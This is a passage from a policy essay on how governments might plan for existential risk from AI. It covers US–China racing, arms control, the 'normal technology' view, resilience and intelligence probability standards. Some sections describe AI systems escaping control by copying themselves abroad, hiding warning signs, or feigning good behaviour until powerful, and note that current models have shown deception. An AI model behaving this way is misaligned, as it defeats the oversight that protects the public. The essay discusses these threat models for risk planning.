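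Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to fear that China was racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs so much electricity and so many well-known researchers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety work. Espionage creates a similar problem, because China keeps up if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

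The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any great power's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the first assumption makes it more likely. To gain a decisive advantage, a system would have to outstrip every other advanced AI as well as every army, which suggests it would improve very quickly. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on its successor a month later, with no time to invent new ones.

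The third danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of the country as easily as they could overpower China. Congress and the courts could give orders but might have no way to enforce them. A race would make this worse because the project would be hurried and secret.

The risk of war follows most directly from the assumptions. Racing also endangers democracy, but an advocate of racing could answer that an American project has some chance of remaining under democratic control and a Chinese one has none. That answer works only if one of the two countries is certain to build superintelligence, so the argument depends on whether both could refrain from building it.

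Katzke and Futerman think they could, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. Their paper illustrates this with a table of scores, but two of the scores seem to have changed places. As printed, holding back is always the better choice, and no dilemma arises. With those scores swapped, the table matches their description (the American score comes first):

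| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, as the United States sees it, that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. On these scores, even a deeply suspicious government should hold back, and inspections would not have to be perfect.

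But the conclusion depends mostly on the scores. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the United States needs to think that China is more likely than not to hold back. If the United States values winning alone above mutual restraint, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust will not help. Katzke and Futerman's solution therefore requires governments to believe that winning the race would be bad for them. That belief rests largely on the claims about danger that governments are said to neglect.

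*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version, recommends starting with talks between the US and Chinese governments on the dangers of superintelligence and how to verify restraint. It calls for President Trump to bring China into the talks by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence, in America or abroad. It adds that the nuclear arms race brought the US closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

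### How dangerous a race would be

International relations scholars do not agree that a race would be so dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on the question, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that a quick race might be safer than a slow one. In her view, states are most likely to miscalculate in the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what a rival can do. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Once AGI arrives, it might make the world calmer by helping leaders foresee how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

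Her argument assumes that governments and companies could observe each other's progress reasonably well. She admits that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive might lose out, and a race gives both sides more reason to be secretive. She also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been much closer to the timetable of Miles Brundage, another contributor, who predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people.

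Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, believes speed itself is the danger, as in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, where rivals skimp on precautions to stay ahead. He has some evidence from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. His evidence concerns firms competing for customers, and a government project might be more careful, or might have fewer outsiders to tell it to slow down.

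James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes an assumption that Aschenbrenner shares with his critics. He argues that AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against its missiles. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never test the plan in real conditions. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons. If he is right, the United States has much less reason to race, and China has much less reason to attack an American project.

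Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still strike first. Fearon's argument would therefore reduce the danger only if officials in both capitals knew and accepted it.

### A different complaint about "AI safety"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the language of AI safety has itself done harm. Since the Cold War, society has set how much risk it will tolerate from nuclear and defence systems, and developers have had to show that their systems stay within that limit. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones of their own. They say that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential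 risks helps to justify military use of AI at a lower standard than other critical systems have to meet.

The government in Katzke and Futerman's example goes ahead with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a far higher risk than aviation regulators accept. They expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flying hours.

Khlaaf and Myers West have little sympathy for existential-risk reasoning, but someone who takes that reasoning seriously can accept much of their criticism. A defence ministry might set up an office for catastrophic AI risk and still buy a chatbot that makes serious mistakes when summarising intelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West's remedy, traditional safety engineering, works best when a system has a defined job and known ways of failing. A general-purpose model has neither. That may be a good reason to keep it out of weapons, but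 it does not help a government decide what to do about a private company building a more powerful one.

### Arms control as a counterexample

People who expect better of security institutions can point to the history of nuclear weapons. In 1958 researchers at RAND, then working mainly for the US Air Force, studied how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. Weapons laboratories developed electronic locks, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The people who ran America's arsenal dealt with this danger even though it came from their own weapons and didn't depend on a hostile state.

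Many leading thinkers on arms control were insiders who moved between RAND, the universities and the Pentagon. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin was unconvinced, but five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. In a joint statement in 1990, they agreed to reduce the incentive for a first strike by favouring weapons that could survive one.

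This is good evidence that national security officials can restrain a race when they see that it endangers their own country. It also supports Katzke and Futerman's argument, which requires only that governments care about national survival. Sears's work makes such cooperation look harder than it was, at least if Belfield is right about missile defence.

The history is less encouraging about how quickly states act. The first treaty to limit the superpowers' main nuclear forces came 27 years after Hiroshima and ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. States had time to learn from frightening events they survived, but they may have much less time with AI.

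Verification is another difficulty. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be as easy to tell apart from ordinary AI as missile silos were to count by satellite, and that no economy yet depends on such a project. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets. In late 2026, Vaynman and Volpe's description fits better, because the leading companies sell their most capable models to the public and use similar models to do AI research. An inspector would therefore have trouble finding a separate superintelligence project to prohibit.

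Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. But the scheme would do little about a civilian model that escaped its makers' control.

### What would tell the two views apart

Both views predict tighter security at laboratories, more spending on AI and limits on exporting chips to rivals, so none of these measures helps show which view is right. Speeches about existential risk are also weak evidence, because officials can give them without changing policy.

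A government's actions when it is clearly ahead would be more revealing. If officials sincerely want a lead to make AI safe, they should be willing to give up some of it for that purpose. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost nobody else did.

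Another test is whether a country keeps the safety rules for its own laboratories after a rival releases an impressive model. If it does, that would be important evidence against the critics. Budgets would also be evidence, especially how much defence and intelligence agencies spend on preventing loss of control at home compared with monitoring foreign projects. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy supports the critics, because it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

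Governments may also do less about either national security or existential risk from AI than both sides expect. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls do not match the security response he expected. A government that sells advanced chips to its rival is hardly treating superintelligence as a threat to its own survival or humanity's.

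A treaty would not necessarily disprove this view, because states may give up only what they can do without. An agreement to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions would be welcome, but it would require little sacrifice from either side, and both could easily keep racing. If the United States and China let inspectors into their leading laboratories and accepted limits on what those laboratories could build, it would be hard to maintain that security institutions respond only to the argument about power.

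## The view that planners should not adopt the argument

A government that races towards superintelligence acts on only half of the argument about existential risk. Some critics think it should adopt neither half, though their reasons differ. Some think the argument gets the technology wrong. Others think it gives planners too little to act on, and a few security officials reject AGI as a planning concept altogether. Still others object to how a small group of donors and researchers brought the argument into government, and to the powers officials might claim in its name.

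### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case against planning around superintelligence. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable, and they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

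People who hold this view mainly argue that inventing a technology is different from using it. After a laboratory improves an AI model, somebody has to turn it into products, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

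Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the step from intelligence to power, which Bostrom's account of decisive strategic advantage also needs. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect organisations to give a system power only after it has proved reliable in less important work. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not get the chance to run a factory.

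One reply is that a capable system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's inner workings and using other AI systems to help catch deception. That may be enough, but only if detection keeps pace with deception, and the essay offers reasons to hope it will more than evidence that it will.

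They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true probability might be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The term is less dismissive than it sounds, because the astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while they were unsure. A planner who followed their example would fund research on misalignment, although researchers cannot directly observe a system that does not exist yet.

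A more serious gap for a defence ministry is that the essay explicitly leaves out military AI, because classified capabilities need a separate analysis. Much of its optimism depends on pressures that are weaker in a secret weapons programme. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful, but a classified project has no customers to lose and few outside regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that states did not race to build nuclear power stations carelessly, since accidents mostly harm the country that has them. But they allow that nuclear weapons, which states did race to build, may be the right comparison for military AI.

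### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation measures such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on models with downloadable weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that such measures can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable bottleneck for AI. They also argue that restriction leaves everyone relying on a few models with the same flaws, just as the wide use of Windows once helped computer worms spread.

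This is a good argument about misuse. Thousands of people might want to send fraudulent emails or order dangerous DNA, and defenders can filter the emails and screen the orders whichever AI model the attacker used. The argument is weaker for loss of control. The first system able to escape its makers would probably come from one of the few companies with the largest data centres, so there would be a bottleneck until others could build one. Even if that took only a few months, the time could be useful for safety work.

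The two authors acknowledge this conflict. Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, reports of AI accidents and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Others, including open models and more competition between developers, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and change course if necessary. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a planner who is unsure which kind of technology AI is should be much slower to encourage open models than to set up a reporting scheme.

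### Fast progress and automated research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out the later version of the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. They want institutions to reform, and criticise people who would protect existing ones from any disruption. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. So far they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

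AI does seem to be speeding up research, however. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the idea but reports on a study by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' progress on benchmarks in one year, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

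In September 2026, Narayanan responded to a similar set of Anthropic figures by arguing that handing tasks to AI is far from automating a whole process. Many software teams still need people even though AI now writes almost all their code. He expects the same in research, where humans would do the work that is hard to specify as a task. But he also wrote that human control over AI could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it. He thinks regulators should target that loop rather than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

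This is a large concession. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, had already said that the normal-technology framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. Hendrycks and Khoja chose almost the same event as the clearest trigger for sabotage under MAIM. Narayanan would regulate recursive self-improvement, and doubts that it would lead to superintelligence even if it happened. But a planner who agrees with him still has to watch for it and decide beforehand what to do, because decades of slow adoption would not be much of a guide once it happened. As *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects, gradual early effects do not show that a technology will keep resembling earlier ones.

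### Planning for accidents

The argument that AI might cause human extinction implies that prevention is extremely important. But a planner who accepts it cannot use it to decide which computers to protect or whom to train, and there would be no recovery to organise after extinction.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) sets extinction aside and prepares for a world where AI accidents are common. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. For example, one fault might start a fire while another silences the alarm, and everything happens too quickly for anyone to work out what is wrong. AI agents would add fast, unpredictable behaviour to systems already prone to such accidents. To show how errors spread,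 Jackson uses a 2024 incident that did not involve AI, in which a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of $13 billion.

Jackson presents resilience as a way to beat rivals, which a ministry may find more persuasive than an appeal on behalf of humanity. A country that develops advanced AI first has only begun to collect the benefits, and it must pay for accidents along the way. In his illustration, a runner-up whose accidents cost 5 per cent less can eventually overtake it.

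The size of the effect depends on how much damage accidents do. In this invented example, AI is worth 100 a year to each country before subtracting the damage from accidents. The runner-up starts three years late and neither gains nor loses anything until then.

| Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | When the runner-up's total is higher |
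|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 543 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 105 | −5 | 0.25 | From the start |

Resilience determines who wins the contest only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefit. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the more optimistic scenarios, but a government that expects one of those will still be tempted to put speed first.

His practical suggestions are specific enough for an official to use. Companies would limit what AI agents can access and how fast they can act. Power grids and emergency services would keep ways of working without AI. Data centres would be able to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others, and the authorities would decide in advance who may order a shutdown. Most of these measures work without anyone knowing whether the culprit is a hacker, a foreign state or an AI system acting alone.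 Some of his suggestions, such as better defences against disease, would be worthwhile even if AI caused no trouble, since they also help with natural outbreaks.

Governments have nevertheless been slow to invest in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by executive action. Defence ministries could do some of the work, but hospitals, local governments and private grid operators would have to do much of the rest.

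### How far resilience helps against loss of control

These measures, like the response teams that Generous and colleagues recommend, would mainly help against an escaped AI system whose abilities were still limited. Essential services could keep running if engineers had to switch off other AI systems while they searched for the escaped one.

Isolating one customer in one building would achieve little against an AI system that had already copied itself to several countries. Manual controls might keep the water running, but they would not remove the AI system.

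A planner who funds only measures that help in every future will also miss some that matter enormously in just one. International inspections of the most advanced AI projects, for example, might be a waste of money if AI is a normal technology and essential if it is not. Defence ministries already accept this kind of risk when they spend money on nuclear weapons.

Jackson writes that his focus on intermediate scenarios is not an argument for ignoring the extremes or against prevention. His reasoning supports a sensible rule for budgets, which is to start with measures that help in most futures and fund those designed only for loss of control if their benefits justify the cost. Some of the latter might well be worth funding.

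### Who brought the argument into government

A planner could think the argument is sound and still doubt that a security agency should adopt it without public consent. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised this concern in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk, and they consider human extinction worth studying. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the question of what could kill everyone with a contested moral view about the kind of future humanity should have, and most people have never been asked whether they share that view.

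Cremer and Kemp also warn that the approach could encourage securitization and dangerous remedies. One of their examples is Bostrom's later suggestion that a civilisation might need extremely intrusive surveillance if some new technology made mass destruction easy. Bostrom was not recommending surveillance now, but an interior ministry might read him that way. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the ethics from the study of the risks, and to give the public more say in what governments do about them.

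Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had feared the paper would cost them funding. The fear is understandable because so much of the field's money came from one source, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. He later worked in the Biden White House and then led RAND.

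In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December it reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows towards any policy agenda. RAND defended its advice on the order, saying this was the kind of work it exists to do.

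The reporting is good evidence that the network had access, but it does not show that a donor dictated anyone's conclusions. RAND's researchers have not all taken the same position, since Mitre asked senators to plan for loss of control while Jackson set extinction aside. If the money had an effect, it was more likely on who was hired and which questions were studied, which is harder to detect. The network's opponents also have money. In 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

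### Emergency powers

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary". It acts on harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people who would not be directly responsible for them, and it bypasses ordinary government through means such as emergency declarations. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. In their example, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use the software. Officials also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The restrictions were later rolled back, and encryption now protects online banking.

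An argument about human extinction could justify all three features at once for as long as the danger lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the claim that AI might cause extinction.

But many reasonable people also reject the claim that advanced AI is safe. A company that builds a system its own researchers think might kill everyone is imposing a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and a government that does nothing allows this. Acting on the argument also doesn't require emergency powers. California's legislature debated an AI safety bill in public in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Secrecy is harder to avoid once the work moves to an intelligence agency, which is a reason to give as much of the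 work as possible to civilian bodies and to make the agencies report the rest to elected representatives.

### Where the argument came from and whether it is sound

Some critics trace the argument back further than its donors. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), find the origins of current debates in 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's. Salvaggio quotes an earlier version of the idea from the mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

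None of this makes the argument false. Leó Szilárd read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Officials would have made a serious mistake if they had dismissed his warning because he had read the novel.

An argument's origin affects how much it matters that many people repeat it. Intelligence analysts call it "circular reporting" when several reports look independent but come from the same source. If five think tanks share a donor and hire from the same fellowships, their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate judgments. An agency can allow for this by checking who paid for each study and by hiring people from outside the network to look for errors. It can also run its own tests of whether AI systems deceive their overseers or resist being switched off.

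## Whether planners can act on probabilities that cannot be checked

No test can measure how likely a future AI system is to escape human control, although an intelligence agency can test whether today's systems deceive their overseers. Any estimate of that likelihood rests on judgment and cannot be checked against past cases. People who disagree about planning for existential risk often disagree about whether such an estimate can justify spending money, let alone attacking a data centre. Security institutions have faced versions of this problem before, with mixed results.

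### The words available to an analyst

Intelligence analysts in the United States work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies. An analyst who states how likely something is must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
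|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. On this scale, 10 per cent is "very unlikely" and 3 per cent is "almost no chance". The scale has no term for chances below 1 per cent, so an analyst who thought the chance was one in a thousand would overstate it by a factor of ten to fifty by using the nearest term, "remote".

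An estimate is also incomplete unless the analyst states the period it covers. If the danger were the same every year until 2100, a 10 per cent chance over the whole period would be about 0.7 per cent over five years, which is too small for the scale. The danger probably isn't constant, since it depends on when someone builds a sufficiently capable system.

Estimates of catastrophe are higher than estimates of extinction. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. These estimates are a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because the experts' examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Twenty computer failures as costly as the CrowdStrike incident of 2024 would together exceed that financial threshold.

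Everyday phrases can also mislead. A UK government paper reported that many experts thought an existential threat from advanced AI "highly unlikely". On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, that phrase means a 10 to 20 per cent chance. The paper was summarising outside experts, who presumably meant something much lower.

The directive handles weak evidence by separating likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts may not put the two in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a loss of control within five years is very unlikely, then add that confidence in this judgment is low. This is an honest way to report a probability nobody can check, but the minister or general reading it must still work out what low confidence should mean for a budget.

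### Starting from the disaster

Under the directive, analysts should consider alternatives when an improbable event could have a high impact. The standard technique for this is high-impact, low-probability analysis, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends when people are convinced that an event is unlikely and have given little thought to its consequences. The primer's examples include the fall of the Shah of Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union. An analyst could apply the technique's five steps to loss of control as follows.

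1. Define the outcome clearly. For example, an AI system is running on computers in several countries, and no government can shut down every copy.
2. Work out one or more plausible pathways to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps both a sudden loss of control and a gradual one. In a sudden case, a system might escape from a laboratory and copy itself. In a gradual case, companies and armies might hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back.
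3. Add events that could trigger the change or speed it up, such as a war that persuades a government to drop its safeguards.
4. List the signs that would show events were moving down each pathway. For the sudden case, these might include stolen passwords and unexplained use of computing power. For the gradual case, an analyst might track how many power grids could still run without AI.
5. Identify what could prevent the outcome or make it less bad, such as legal powers to shut down a data centre.

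The technique does not require a probability. An analyst who thinks the chance of loss of control is one in a million can do the same work as one who thinks it is one in ten, and the result is a list of things to watch. This makes it the official method best suited to that risk.

Watching for warning signs works less well in the gradual case, because the signs look much like commercial success. A bank that lets AI approve its loans may be saving money, and only the sum of thousands of such choices would be dangerous. In the sudden case, a capable system might hide the signs. There is also little evidence that structured methods of analysis like this one help in general. When RAND researchers reviewed such methods, they found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to learn whether the methods improved their work.

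A government also can't use a list of warning signs alone to decide how much to spend, because it has to compare the risk from AI with the risks from floods, terrorism and other threats.

### The reasonable worst case

British planners make this comparison on the risk register's grid, where they place the worst plausible version of each risk, known as the "reasonable worst-case scenario". The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario, estimates its likelihood over two or five years, and scores its impact.

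Under the older version of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, a risk generally got onto the list only if there was evidence of at least a one in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had both the intent and the capability. Officials could put a risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it. Loss of control of advanced AI could fail the evidence test even if its true probability was high.

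The grid can also hide a serious danger that is on the list. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, with a 3 per cent chance each year and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. Multiplying these gives 22,500 deaths a year. An event that killed everyone in Britain would match that figure at an annual chance of only about one in 3,000. Over five years that is less than 0.2 per cent, which falls in the lowest of the five likelihood bands.

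The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* criticised the method for other reasons. Planners had concentrated on influenza and assumed in 2019 that even a bad outbreak of any other new disease would kill only about 200 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Planners had also prepared to cope with a pandemic but had hardly considered how to stop it spreading. Neglecting prevention would be a worse mistake with human extinction, because nobody would survive to respond.

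The Inquiry wants planners to consider several scenarios for each risk and to give likelihood less weight. It quotes the Royal Academy of Engineering, which told the government that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation" because it is hard to assess with confidence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, replied that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios.

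Even if planners give probability less weight, they cannot ignore it. If they ranked dangers by impact alone, an invasion by hostile aliens would come joint first with a misaligned superintelligence, so they still need some way to tell the two apart.

The British government mostly avoids relying on probabilities for AI. It classes the technology as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that wears a country down, like climate change. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, uses workshops and scenarios because its methodologists think probabilities work less well for such problems. The analysis looks ahead 20 years and more, which is an improvement, but its advice to people running workshops is less helpful for considering existential risk. It suggests that they may begin with an exercise in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable, but advises them to steer the discussion back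 if it becomes too utopian or dystopian, since the future will probably be a mixture.

The entry on AI covers fraud, job losses, cyber attacks, an arms race and the risk that progress will outpace safety measures, but not loss of control. A sudden loss of control does not fit naturally into this system. It would be an emergency, which belongs in the register, but the register's method handles probabilities like this one badly.

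### Whether a bomb could burn the sky

At least once, scientists working for an army tried to calculate the chance that their own project would destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, it could spread through the whole atmosphere.

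The physicists had satisfied themselves before the first test in July 1945 that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot region would lose as radiation. The fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses, and the losses were always larger, even with what they called extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react.

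The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose. In the passage reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, the physicists called this the "only disquieting feature", because the ratio of energy losses to energy gains fell to about 1.6. But reaching such a temperature would have taken a far larger bomb than any they were considering. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that another process, Compton scattering, would drain enough energy to make a chain reaction impossible even then.

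The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project, for a magazine article in 1959. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

This story is probably inaccurate, though it appeals to anyone who wants officials to set limits on existential risk. The 1946 report contains no such probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 per cent, and converting that into three in a million would also require an estimate of how likely the physics is to be wrong. In his memoir, published three years before Buck's article, Compton instead wrote that the scientists had to reach a firm and reliable conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical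 division, said in an interview that appears in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had looked at the problem soon after Teller raised it and did not think there was a real danger.

The figure survived anyway. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) describes how an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the fear in the 1970s.

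If Compton did set the limit at three in a million, it was stricter than it looks. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War was killing more than 25,000 people a day. Someone who counted only the deaths of people then alive would have accepted that risk to end the war a day sooner. Compton would have refused it only if he also cared about future generations, or thought some risks are wrong to take regardless of the expected deaths.

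The episode is good evidence that a military project can stop to examine an existential risk when its own scientists raise one. It is weaker evidence that the same could happen with AI, because the bomb's designers had equations for what they feared, and no comparable equations exist for how a superintelligent system would behave. The designers could make every assumption too pessimistic and still calculate a reassuring answer.

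The equations were no guarantee, because even the people best qualified to do the calculation can leave something out. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" acknowledges that its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory basis in experiment. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would stay inert.

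### When 1 per cent counts as certain

Officials have also acted on small probabilities with too little calculation. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 per cent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

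The CIA director flew to Pakistan to press its president about the scientists. This immediate response was sensible, because ruling out even an unlikely nuclear terrorist attack was well worth a trip and some interrogations.

Suskind argues that the same attitude lay behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invaders found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, and at least 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years that followed. But Iraq is not a clean test of the doctrine, because American intelligence agencies had judged with high confidence in October 2002 that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Leaders who believed that did not think they were acting on a 1 per cent chance. The failure was partly due to overconfidence, and Congress responded with a law that led to the first version of Directive 203 in 2007.

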